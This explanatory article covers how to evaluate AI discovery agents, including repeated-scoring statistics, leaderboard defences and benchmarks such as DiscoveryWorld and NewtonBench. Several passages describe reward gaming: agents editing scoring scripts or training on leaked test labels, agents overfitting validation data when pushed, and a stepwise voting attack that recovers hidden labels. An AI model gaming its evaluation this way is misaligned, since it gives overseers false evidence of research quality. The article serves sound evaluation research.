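# How to evaluate automated scientific discovery agents: generalisation and reward gaming

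## What discovery agents do and what an evaluation has to show

A discovery agent is an AI system that proposes hypotheses, designs and runs experiments, and reports results with little human direction. Much of the literature calls such systems "AI scientists". Many work on machine learning, because its experiments are computer programs that an agent can run without a laboratory. Others analyse biological or physical data, and a few control laboratory instruments. Evaluating a discovery agent means finding out how much to trust its reported results. Marking its answers against a key is not enough, because open research questions have no known answers. The agent also often works toward a score, which can rise for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research.

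### One research run

Suppose a plant-disease laboratory has a classifier, a program that sorts photographs of leaves into healthy and diseased, and it gets 70% of them right. The laboratory gives a discovery agent the code, several thousand labelled photographs and a computer, and instructs it to raise the accuracy. The agent's first question is which photographs the classifier gets wrong. After examining the errors, it forms the hypothesis that the classifier relies on the background, since growers photographed most of the diseased leaves on a white bench. Its experiment is to remove the background from every photograph, retrain the classifier and test it on 200 photographs not used in training. In its analysis, the agent compares the new result of 156 correct answers with the earlier 140. It then claims that removing the background raises accuracy from 70% to 78% because the classifier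 can no longer use the bench as a clue.

*StatefulDiscovery* (2026) describes the same cycle in general terms. Observed phenomena suggest hypotheses, hypotheses determine the tests, and the results change what the agent may claim. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presents a working version. Its system generates ideas, discards those too close to existing papers, plans a list of experiments and edits code to run them. If the code crashes, the system can retry up to four times. After each result, it takes notes and plans the next experiment, for up to five rounds. It then writes a paper, which an automated reviewer scores.

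The environment is everything the agent works within: files, data, tools, any simulator, and the rules. The 78% is a visible score if the agent can see it while working and so can optimise it. Agents seldom stop at one attempt. Hill-climbing means repeatedly changing a method and keeping the changes that raise the score. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, so retraining the leaf classifier with another seed might give 77% or 79%. The run log, or trajectory, is the full record of the agent's commands, outputs and recorded reasoning.

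### From language model to agent

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by computing the probability of the next token given the tokens before it. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of internal numbers that training adjusts. The model can't run experiments by itself. A harness, also called a scaffold, turns it into an agent by supplying tools, memory and a working loop. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), the harness is software that formats a prompt, passes the model's commands to the tools, appends the output to the conversation and calls the model again until a stopping condition holds. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Agents can fine-tune other models as part of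 their experiments. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples and brought it near the released model's scores on ten kinds of misbehaviour.

Any test result reflects both the model and the harness, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes in its definitions. How much each contributes is less clear. Ríos-García and colleagues attributed 41.4% of the explained variation in success to the model's reasoning ability and 1.5% to the harness. Scripps AI Enablement's *How autonomous AI scientists are evaluated* cites a biomedical benchmark on which the harness mattered more. Moving Claude Opus 4.7 from one harness to another raised its score from 63.9 to 73.3, while a model generation made a difference of 3.8 points. Much of the disagreement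 is probably because Ríos-García and colleagues compared two fairly plain harnesses and three models of very unequal strength.

Automated discovery dates back to at least the 1960s, when DENDRAL inferred molecular structures from mass spectra. In the 2000s, the robot Adam chose and physically carried out experiments on yeast genes. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, counts Adam as the first machine to make novel discoveries through its own cycles of hypothesis and experiment. The language-model wave began in August 2024 with The AI Scientist, which went from idea to finished machine-learning paper for under $15, using deliberately small experiments. In November 2025, *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) described a system that ran for up to 12 hours and, in an average run, executed 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers. Later runs were much longer. Sina's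 *当AI研究员跑了十二周，它学会了什么，又学不会什么* (2026) describes twelve weeks in which engineers on Amazon's book-recommendation team ran a 630-line script in production, with a language model editing training code and keeping the changes that helped. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the company's agents could complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people still stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Ha (2026), in *The Agentic Scientist*, names short-sighted hill-climbing as a continuing weakness of fully autonomous agents.

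### Where a grader can attach

A grader is the program, model or person that turns the agent's output into a score. In the leaf example, it could score the 78% figure, the paper the agent writes, the explanation about backgrounds, or the steps in the run log.

Checking the number takes little effort and can be repeated. It also guards against unsupported claims of success. In Anthropic's example, an agent says it has booked a flight, and the grader should look for the reservation in the database. But an agent can get the number right with very little understanding. *EurekaBench* (2026) found agents that predicted very accurately but, on many problems, proposed mechanisms that violated common-sense assumptions. *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026), built on published laboratory data, scores the best design an agent finds separately from what the agent has learned. Some agents found strong designs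 but could not rank untested ones, and others ranked well but missed the best designs.

Grading the finished paper usually means using an LLM judge, a language model that grades work or checks it for rule-breaking. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) compared its judge with real conference decisions. On papers from 2025, which the judge could not have seen in training, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers) was 66%, the same as for human reviewers in an earlier consistency study. But the judge erred towards accepting papers, while the human reviewers erred towards rejecting them. The judge accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for the human reviewers, so a pass from it is weak evidence. Even a better judge could not reliably detect fabrication from the text alone, because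 a paper reporting a fabricated 78% can read exactly like one reporting a real 78%. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) therefore adds reviewers who see the code and results as well as the text, and warns against relying on the text-only reviewer alone.

The agent's explanation needs its own check. In *Position*, Eulig (2026) gave coding agents a simulated light detector buried in ice and asked whether photon arrival times could distinguish two particles, muons and electrons. Three of the five agents that worked without hints measured the share of photons arriving in the first fifth or quarter of each event, and concluded that electrons produce the sharper early flash. The measure separated the particles well at 10 metres, averaging 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, but at 25 metres both averaged 0.51. With a fixed window of one nanosecond, muons had the larger early share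 in the same 10-metre events, 0.37 against 0.17. The agents had measured a side effect of photon counts and explained it with the wrong physics. Eulig counted seven such cases across 28 runs, all on one task in one simulator, so the rate is a poor guide to other settings. An evaluator can still check explanations in those settings with little effort, by rerunning the agent's measure under a neighbouring condition and seeing whether the explanation holds.

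Human experts can also check a report claim by claim. Mitchener and colleagues had scientists check 102 statements from three Kosmos reports. The scientists reproduced 85.5% of the statements based on data analysis and confirmed 82.1% of those drawn from the literature. They confirmed 57.9% of the statements that combined data analysis and literature into an interpretation, which are the ones that amount to a discovery. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) automates a similar review with 29 checks on the evidence behind an agent's own claim, including controls, robustness and consistency across datasets.

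Grading the process means reading the run log. Ríos-García and colleagues did this for more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific domains. The agent gathered a result and then did not use it in 68% of the logs, and it revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. Grading only the final answers could not have produced these figures. A language model labelled the logs, and the tested models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120b) are well behind those of late 2026, so the present rates may be quite different.

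### Three questions about one number

An evaluation of the leaf result has to show whether the finding is true, whether it holds beyond the setting where the agent found it, and whether the score came from the research. The agent could have reached the same 78% in at least five ways, and the answers to these questions depend on which one occurred.

The gain may be real. Backgrounds did mislead the classifier, and removing them helps on leaves from anywhere.

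A reported improvement may be luck. A classifier whose true accuracy is 70% will get 156 or more right out of 200 new photographs less than 1% of the time, so that result from a single experiment would be fairly convincing. It is much less convincing if the agent tried a hundred changes and reported the best, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be high even when no change helps. Under King's rule for machine science, anyone weighing the evidence must count the whole search, including the analyses the agent dropped. The practical check is a held-out test, in which somebody scores the final method once, preferably with several seeds, on data or tasks the agent never had. A related failure is adaptive overfitting, where the agent uses its past scores on the same 200 photographs to choose each new attempt and ends up with a method fitted to them.

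Alternatively, the gain may be real but local. Suppose all the pictures came from one nursery with white benches. New photographs from that nursery would confirm the 78%, but accuracy would fall back to 70% on photographs from a farm. Only an out-of-distribution test, which uses a different source or a harder range of cases, would expose this. King distinguishes three grades of solidity. A result is repeatable if the same method and equipment produce it again, reproducible if it survives a change of operator, laboratory or implementation, and robust if the conclusion holds across a relevant range of conditions. Rerunning the agent's script shows only repeatability, the lowest grade. A method transfers if it was found in one setting and also works on another dataset, model, scale or field. Transfer is a property of the finding, so even a versatile agent can report a finding that works in no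 other setting.

The agent may have remembered the answer or looked it up, because the test answers or the known solution were in its training data or in sources it can search. This is called contamination. If the model had seen the labels of the 200 photographs, the 78% is not a valid measure of the classifier. If it had read a competition winner's advice to remove backgrounds, the improvement is real and may transfer widely, but the agent discovered nothing, and its success predicts little about problems that nobody has solved. King considers tests restricted to knowledge from before a given date stronger than plain rediscovery, and regards an unsolved problem, with the question and the human contributions recorded in advance, as the strongest test.

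Finally, the agent may have tampered with the measurement. It might find the 200 labels in a neighbouring folder and train on them, or edit the scoring script so that it skips blurred pictures. Reward gaming, which most sources call reward hacking, means raising the score by exploiting how it is measured instead of doing the intended research. This definition depends on what the designers intended, and they may not foresee every good solution. Anthropic describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy, failed the task as written, and got the customer a better result than the designers had foreseen. The boundary between gaming and ordinary bad practice is also unclear. Kasirzadeh's *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* lists easy benchmarks, leaked test data, misused metrics and selection after the fact. The hypothesis about backgrounds could be correct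 even if the agent tampered with the score, so evidence of gaming removes the support for a claim without refuting it.

### Why question-answering benchmarks miss this

The usual test of a language model counts how many of its answers to a fixed list of questions match the stored correct answers. Such a test could show that a model knows backgrounds can mislead image classifiers, but it does not require the model to run an experiment, search through a hundred variants or make a claim that others could check to see how widely it holds. Ai2's *Evaluating agents for scientific discovery* (2026) reports that in 2022, models with an A on a school science exam failed more than 90% of ScienceWorld, a simulated world where they had to carry out experiments on the same material. By early 2025, leading models had reached the low 80s on ScienceWorld. Low question scores can also mislead. *Evaluating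 Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025) found models that showed promise on whole research projects despite low scores on the component questions. *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) objects that a benchmark that supplies the question does not test whether a model can notice one worth asking.

Tasks without fixed answers are harder to evaluate consistently. *Boundlessness Overtaking Benchmarks* reviews the published evaluations of systems from the chemistry agent ChemCrow to Kosmos and finds that they often rely on 3 to 20 samples, with each team using its own criteria. Executable tasks can also be unsound tests. *Scientist World* (2026) repeats earlier warnings that agent benchmarks can leak through weak held-out sets and reward shortcuts. Researchers have responded with several study designs, which suit different questions.

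| Study design | Is the finding true? | Does it hold elsewhere? | Did the score come from the research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of repeated scoring | Limits how much luck can explain | Only for new data from the same source | No |
| Simulated worlds with hidden rules | Yes, because the designers know the rule | Only within the simulator | Partly: invented rules leave little to recall |
| Tasks from published research | Yes, where the published result is sound | Seldom | Doubtful, since the model may know the paper |
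| Optimisation against human records | Yes for the score, less so for the explanation | Only with a separate held-out test | Only after inspection of the code |
| Transfer experiments | Partly: luck rarely repeats | Yes, for the settings tried | Partly: many tricks fail in a new setting |
| Observed cheating | No | No | Yes, for the cases that investigators catch |
| Planted faults and audits of papers | Partly: whether the reported numbers reproduce | Seldom | Yes, for the faults under study |
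| Searches of run logs | Seldom | No | Yes, as far as the log is complete and the judge reliable |

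## What repeated scoring does to a hidden test

A hidden test can still mislead if the agent sees its scores but not the answers. Choosing the best of many attempts raises the score by a few points through luck, and this effect is easy to calculate. Adaptive overfitting, in which earlier scores guide later attempts, could in theory inflate the score far more, although neither people nor agents have come near that limit in ordinary work.

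### The best of many equal methods

Suppose an agent tries 150 methods that are all equally good, each with a true accuracy of 70%. Their measured scores still differ, because the test is only a sample of possible photographs. With a test of about 525 photographs, the standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the true accuracy, is 2 points.

Chance differences of this kind roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Let Φ(z) be the probability that one score lands less than z standard errors above the truth. If the scores are independent, all 150 stay below that level with probability Φ(z)^150. Setting this equal to one half gives the median height of the best score:

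Φ(z)^150 = 0.5, so Φ(z) = 0.5^(1/150) ≈ 0.9954, and z ≈ 2.6.

The average height is almost the same. The best method therefore looks about 5 points (2.6 × 2) better than it is, and its expected score falls from 75% to 70% on new photographs. With only 200 photographs, the standard error is about 3.2 points, and the best of a hundred useless changes would score about 78% on average, the same figure the leaf agent reported.

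More attempts add little to this inflation. With 1,000 equally good methods, the highest score is about 3.2 standard errors too high, or 6.5 points. The inflation is smaller when the methods are similar. Variants of one classifier tend to misjudge the same photographs, so their scores are correlated, and a correlation of 0.75 would halve the 5-point inflation. An agent that always keeps the highest score can still spend a whole run selecting methods on chance differences, as some older models did.

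### When scores guide the next attempt

This calculation assumes that all the methods were fixed before anyone saw a score. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a paper on competition leaderboards, starts from a standard bound for that case. With k methods (or queries) and n test items, the probability that at least one score is wrong by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). Solving for ε shows that the error scales as √(log k / n).

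The bound fails once the agent chooses each method in the light of earlier scores, because the method then depends on the test items. The error can now grow like √(k/n). For 10,000 test items and 1,000 queries, ignoring constants:

- queries fixed in advance: √(6.9 / 10,000) ≈ 0.026, or 2.6 points
- adaptive queries: √(1,000 / 10,000) ≈ 0.32, or 32 points

Every score carries some information about the hidden labels. On a test with yes-or-no labels and exact scores, an agent can submit any list of answers, then change the first answer and submit again. If the score rises, the new answer is correct, and if it falls, the old one was. Repeating this for each of the n items recovers every label in about n submissions, without the agent looking at any of the inputs.

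Blum and Hardt describe an attack that needs far fewer:

1. Submit k lists of random answers. Each gets about half the items right, but by luck one scores 50.4% and another 49.6%.
2. Discard every list that scored below 50%.
3. For each item, take the majority answer among the lists that remain.

Each remaining list is right slightly more often than it is wrong, and the vote adds up these advantages while most of the random errors cancel. With 1,000 lists and 10,000 items, the final list would score about 57% on the hidden test and 50% on other data. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 4,000 labels used for the leaderboard and 8,000 kept separate. The final list scored much better than chance on the leaderboard but no better than chance on the separate labels.

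In this attack only the last submission depends on earlier scores, whereas in hill-climbing nearly every submission does, because the agent builds on whichever changes did well on the same items. The agent can therefore inflate its score without intending to cheat. Statisticians knew of this problem long before there were agents. In Freedman's 1983 simulation, the analyst selects the variables that seem related to an outcome and then fits a model to them on the same data. The model shows significant relationships even when the data are pure noise. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) concludes that standard significance levels do not account for all the analyses somebody could have run or left out.

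### Protecting the test

The simplest protection is a final test that the evaluator uses only once. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, splits each hidden test into a public part, used for scores during the competition, and a private part, used for the final ranking. A single score on 10,000 untouched items has a standard error of at most half a percentage point. But if the agent's supervisors see the private score and send the agent back to improve its method, the private part becomes another source of feedback and no longer provides this protection.

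Limiting queries also works. Cutting 1,000 submissions to 10 lowers the worst-case figure from 32 points to about 3, but ten scores do not allow much hill-climbing. Rounding scores gives little protection unless the rounding is coarse. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, but the voting attack succeeds whenever the rounding error is below about 1/√n, which is one point for 10,000 items. Rounding coarsely enough to stop the attack would also hide many real improvements.

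*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a better approach, based on description length. Suppose everything the agent has learned from a test of n examples fits into b bits. There are then at most 2^b possible histories, and each determines the agent's next method without consulting the test again. The ordinary bound therefore applies, with 2^b times as many methods to cover. Because the bound depends on the logarithm of that number, the error grows like √(b/n). Releasing one bit for each of k submissions gives √(k/n) again, so a test can be reused many more times if scoring releases much less than one bit per submission on average.

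The reusable holdout lets the agent work freely on the training data but consult the held-out data only through a program. The program compares a method's results on the two sets. If they are close, it only confirms that. If they differ, it returns a figure with random noise added, so that no single held-out item has much influence on the answer. The number of questions the program can answer grows exponentially with n, the number of held-out items, provided the agent overfits at most on the order of n² times. An agent that overfits more often than that would use up the test.

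Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler. The leaderboard publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a fixed margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. With a margin of one point, there can be at most about a hundred new records, however many submissions arrive. The guaranteed error is of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). In the running example that is about 12 points, ignoring constants, and a million submissions raise it only to 13. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) adds randomness and improves the dependence on n from n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4). The Ladder's drawback is that an agent whose attempt fails cannot learn how badly it failed.

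The Ladder's guarantee weakens when agents run in parallel. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so ten agents with separate Ladders could need ten times as many items. Blum and Hardt instead propose running one Ladder for each rank on the board, shared by all participants. The leaderboard for AI agents in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) also requires a minimum improvement for first place, but does so to exclude trivial changes and numerical discrepancies.

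Detailed feedback is a more serious problem, because many benchmarks publish a score for each task. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) studied leaderboards that let users choose how to weight the tasks. With a fixed number of tasks, the test size needed for k submissions grows like log k. Once the number of tasks is of the order of log k, it grows like √k, because a submission can then set a record under many different weightings. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks with thousands of random rules for sending each question to one of two existing models, and combined the successful rules by majority vote. When the attacker saw task-by-task results for submissions that no earlier submission had beaten on every task, the final rule ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials. When the attacker saw only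 new records in the overall score, this happened in 48.5% of trials. These were deliberate attacks, mostly with 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

### Evidence from Kaggle and from agents

Ordinary competition entrants have overfitted very little. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In nearly all of them the two scores rose together. If entrants had fitted their methods to the public items, public scores would have kept rising while private scores stalled. The busiest competition scored on accuracy received 35,247 submissions (k) on about 249,000 public items (n), which makes √(k/n) 38 points, yet even its top tenth of submissions showed little sign of overfitting.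 In other competitions, the effects of overfitting among top entries were typically below one point.

The exceptions mostly had small tests (one had only 90 public items) or a public part that differed systematically from the private one. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum, far more than the leaf laboratory's 200. They found more small discrepancies than chance would produce, so there was probably some overfitting, but too little to change the conclusions. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), a study of automated tuning, is a little less reassuring, because about 40% of runs showed some overfitting to the validation score.

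Blum and Hardt suggest an explanation for such results: entrants who react only to clear improvements over their previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule on their own. But an agent can submit hundreds of times in a day and react to the smallest change in score, and in one Anthropic study agents could submit without limit. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether the Kaggle result carries over to agents.

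Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, ran agents based on Claude Opus on eight machine-learning tasks, for up to several hundred rounds each. Scores on the reused validation data stayed close to scores on untouched data. The agents did at least as well when they learned only whether each attempt beat the best so far, so they seem to have made little use of the exact scores. The methods they found were also simple to describe. A fresh agent received the training data, no validation scores, and a summary of at most 32 tokens, which is too short to record the quirks of thousands of test items. It came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints.

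The same agents overfitted readily when Bertran and colleagues gave them direct access to the validation examples, told them to maximise the validation score at all costs, and on several tasks made the validation set smaller or its labels noisier. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data. Many of the agents had trained on the validation examples. Fresh agents working from summaries could not reproduce these gains, so this check identified all 38 cases, with 6 false alarms among the other 64 checkpoints.

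A longer search by a much weaker model shows that a reused test can overstate the total gain only slightly even when many of the accepted changes don't help. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct propose up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds. When they simply kept the best scorer, using 2,000 reused test items, the final classifier was 7.04 points better than the starting one on untouched data. The reused test overstated the gain by only 0.43 points, and by 0.15 with 10,000 items. Yet nearly 20% of the accepted changes had not helped. Under Sun and colleagues' remedy, the agent learns only which change, if any, the evaluator accepted, and acceptance requires stronger evidence as the search goes on. This method made no false acceptances and ended with almost the same improvement, 7.02 points. A standard correction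 for the number of tests also made none, although with 2,000 items it accepted so few changes that the gain was only 2.35 points. Because that correction ignores adaptivity, the false acceptances in this experiment look more like chance than adaptive overfitting.

The Kaggle result therefore seems to carry over to agents that see only scores, submit hundreds of times and face several thousand test items. It gives little reassurance about agents that can read the test data or are scored on 200 photographs. All of this evidence concerns new data from the same source, and Roelofs and colleagues suspect that a change of source is now a more pressing problem than reuse of the test.

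### When the score measures the wrong thing

A perfectly protected test can still reward the wrong behaviour, as one drawn entirely from the nursery with white benches would. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal account of such mismatches. They work in reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions and a reward function assigns each policy an expected total reward, J. Let J₁ be the proxy, the reward that the designers can measure, and J₂ the true reward, which they care about. The pair is hackable if the available policies include two, π and π′, such that

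J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, switching from π to π′ raises the measured reward and lowers the true one.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning the other two rooms earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2, so this proxy is hackable. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or does not, because the one room it leaves out is worth no more than either room it counts.

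That safety disappears if the robot may act at random. A policy that cleans only the attic, with probability 0.5, earns 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with probability 0.4 earns 0.4 on the proxy and 1.4 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues' main theorem generalises this to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning a region in which every small adjustment of the action probabilities gives another available policy. On such a set, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one is constant or both rank all the policies identically. The proof uses the fact that a policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so each reward function ranks policies along one direction in a space of frequencies. If two directions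 differ, some small step raises one reward and lowers the other, and in an open set that step is always available. The theorem still applies when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered, because those sets also contain open sets. By contrast, when the set of policies is finite, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, provided that at least two of the policies behave differently.

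For a discovery agent, the visible score is the proxy and good research is the true goal. The theorem suggests that no score short of a perfect ranking of research quality is safe against every possible change in behaviour. But it assumes a finite environment and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action, and it does not account for how likely an agent is to find a harmful policy or how much harm would follow. A proxy and a true goal count as a hackable pair even when their only mismatch is an excellent policy with a low score, which an agent optimising the score would probably never reach. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict for these reasons. Experiments are needed to measure how often hacking happens, and they cite one study in which optimising hand-made proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings.

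## Simulated worlds with hidden rules

An evaluator who builds the world an agent studies knows whether the agent's findings are true. The evaluator writes a rule into a simulator, a program that computes the outcome of every experiment, and gives the agent instruments but not the rule. The agent runs experiments and reports the rule it infers, and a grader compares the report with the program. In a simulated version of the leaf laboratory, the evaluator would decide in advance whether backgrounds mislead the classifier. Contamination is also easier to prevent than in tasks taken from published papers, because a newly invented rule is not in the agent's training data.

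ScienceWorld, which Ai2 released in 2022, used this design with school science. The agent types commands in a text world of ten connected places, such as a kitchen and a greenhouse, with about 200 kinds of object. In one task, the agent must measure the boiling point of an unknown substance using a thermometer and a stove. Each of the 30 task types has hundreds of random configurations, so memorised answers don't help. But the agent can still rely on textbook knowledge of what a boiling point is and how to find one.

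### DiscoveryWorld

Ai2's harder successor, *DISCOVERYWORLD* (Jansen, Côté and colleagues, 2024), is a text world set in a space colony on the fictional Planet X. The world is a grid of 32 by 32 squares, where an agent can take 14 kinds of action, such as picking up an object or using an instrument on it. The tasks cover eight topics. General scientific knowledge still applies. For example, older artefacts contain less of a radioactive isotope, but the agent has to find out which isotope is informative on Planet X.

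| Topic | What the agent must find out | What the hardest level involves |
|---|---|---|
| Proteomics | Which animal species migrated from elsewhere | Comparing three proteins |
| Chemistry | Which mixture removes rust | Four chemicals in the right proportions |
| Archaeology | Which artefact is oldest | Finding an isotope that can date it |
| Reactor Lab | What determines a crystal's resonance frequency | A quadratic formula |
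| Plant Nutrients | Which soil nutrients plants need | Logical rules, such as one nutrient or another but not both |
| Space Sick | Why local food makes colonists ill | Finding a new way to detect the cause |
| Rocket Science | How to put a rocket into a given orbit | Measuring the planet and choosing the propellant |
| Translation | What an unknown language means | A verb, a number, a colour and an object |

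Each topic has an easy, a normal and a challenge level, and five seeds for each topic and level give 120 tasks. The seed fixes what is randomly generated in the world, including the data, the solution and the starting positions. Ten simpler kinds of task, such as opening doors or measuring one object, help show whether an agent failed at the science or at moving around.

The random variation mostly works. In *EvoBelief*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a formula learned in other Reactor Lab worlds and did not let it run experiments. In ten new worlds, the agent named the right crystal property, which earned half the credit for knowledge, but it never had the right coefficients and completed no task.

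DiscoveryWorld gives separate scores for completing the task, following a sensible procedure and understanding the discovery. In one Reactor Lab world the hidden rule is

frequency = 96 × density + 102.

The agent has two crystals of known frequency and must tune the reactor for two others. If the known crystals had densities of 3 and 5, their frequencies would be 390 and 582. The slope is (582 − 390) / (5 − 3) = 96, and the intercept is 390 − 3 × 96 = 102. The procedure score rewards steps such as measuring every crystal with the right instrument. The knowledge score depends on whether the agent states that frequency depends on density, and whether it gives the formula. An agent could also complete the task without knowing the rule by trying every frequency, an approach that some of the human scientists who tested DiscoveryWorld tried.

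### From first observation to scored explanation

In a Proteomics task at normal difficulty, the agent learns that five animal species live in a nature reserve and that one of them probably came from an isolated island. It has a meter that measures two proteins. To finish, it must drop a red flag beside the statue of the migrant species. Jansen and colleagues print the running list of hypotheses and measurements kept by an agent built on GPT-4o.

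The agent had worked out how to operate the meter by step 10, and it measured its first species at step 13 and its second at step 15. It didn't measure the third until step 150, after walking around a fallen tree and measuring a patch of grass it had mistaken for a pink animal. It had all five readings by step 161.

| Species | Protein A | Protein B |
|---|---|---|
| Spheroid | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Animaplant | 0.76 | 0.67 |
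| Vortisquid | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Prismatic beast | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Echojelly | 0.86 | 0.82 |

Four of the species lie within about 0.1 of their average, while the vortisquid is about 0.5 away from it. At step 162 the agent noted that the vortisquid's protein levels differed significantly from the others and that it was the anomaly. It spent another dozen steps finding the flag and carrying it to the vortisquid's statue.

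The simulator computed the completion and procedure scores. For the knowledge score, an LLM judge, also GPT-4o, read the task and the agent's notes and decided whether the notes clearly stated that the vortisquid was an outlier while the other species clustered together. The judge answered yes and cited the note from step 162. That was slightly generous, since the note does not mention a cluster. The judge was stricter in a Translation task, where it gave the agent no credit because the agent had recorded people using the word "Womple" but had never written that the word meant "bring me".

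### DiscoveryWorld scores since 2024

Of three GPT-4o agents tested in 2024, the one that completed the most tasks finished 38% of the easy ones and 18% at each of the two harder levels. It used ReAct, a simple harness in which the model alternates between writing a thought and taking an action. On Plant Nutrients at normal difficulty, it completed 60% of the tasks but earned no credit for knowledge.

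Jansen and colleagues also recruited eleven scientists with a master's degree or doctorate. On the harder levels, they completed 66% of the tasks on average and scored 55% for knowledge. The comparison with agents is only approximate. The scientists had up to an hour per task and could remember earlier tasks. The agents started afresh each time but could teleport to objects they had already seen.

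Ai2's article of April 2026 reports about 20% for some of the best agents on the harder tasks and about 70% for human scientists. The agent results date from early 2025, and Jansen, quoted in the article, doubted that agents had improved much since. Later experiments partly support this view for plain agents. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with ReAct on two topics at the two harder levels, using 12 new worlds for each combination of topic and level. It completed none of the Reactor Lab tasks and 42% to 50% of the Plant Nutrients tasks. The GPT-4o agent of 2024 had completed none and 40% to 60%, respectively.

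Changing the harness changed the results a lot. Wang and colleagues' own system, EvoBelief, makes the model write down rival hypotheses and accepts a formula only after it has correctly predicted a measurement on a new crystal. With the same GPT-5.4, it completed 83% of the normal and 58% of the challenge tasks in Reactor Lab, and 75% and 83% in Plant Nutrients. Some of this performance reflects engineering for the topic. An early version for Plant Nutrients found the rule in every normal world but completed none of six tasks because it mishandled the planting. Wang and colleagues revised it before the final test on fresh worlds.

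*Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect at the easy level. GLM-5.3-Flash completed 7 of 16 held-out tasks with ReAct and 15 of 16 with a harness developed on other seeds of the same topics. DiscoveryWorld is still not trivial for newer models. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), Gemini 4 succeeded in two of five topics, with one attempt at each. These runs are too few and too different to replace the 20% figure for the whole benchmark, but they show that in 2026 an agent with a suitable harness can solve most of the harder tasks in at least some topics.

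### Changing the laws of physics

Unlike DiscoveryWorld, which lets agents use real science, other benchmarks change the science so that recalling it leads to a wrong answer. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes NewtonBench as a set of 324 tasks from 12 areas of physics. Its designers modified standard laws while keeping the units consistent. For instance, force falls with the square of distance in Newton's law of gravitation, but an altered law might use the cube. An agent that doubled the distance would then measure an eighth of the original force instead of a quarter.

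Each area has 27 tasks, which combine three levels of equation difficulty, three versions of the law and three levels of surrounding complexity. In the simplest setting the hidden law stands alone, and in the others it is part of a system with other, known equations. The agent has a limited number of queries, and for each one it chooses input values and receives the output. It already knows which variables matter, as *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out, so NewtonBench does not test whether an agent can work out what to measure.

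*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) sets out the two measures of success. For symbolic accuracy, an LLM judge decides whether the submitted formula is equivalent to the true one, ignoring the values of constants. Predictive error compares the formula's predictions ŷ with the true values y on 5,000 inputs:

RMSLE = √( (1/N) Σ [log(ŷ + 1) − log(y + 1)]² ).

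For large values this is roughly a proportional error, so predictions that are all 10% too high score about 0.1. A formula with the right shape but badly wrong constants would pass on symbolic accuracy and predict poorly. It is also possible for a wrong formula to predict well over the sampled range. *EurekaBench* also separates prediction from explanation, and its judge can run experiments in the same environment when grading the explanation.

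On NewtonBench, reasoning models found 70% to 100% of the laws in the easiest setting, but only two models exceeded 6% in the hardest (Lorup, 2026, *Openhagen Worlds*). These results come from the original NewtonBench paper, presented in April 2026, so they predate the current models.

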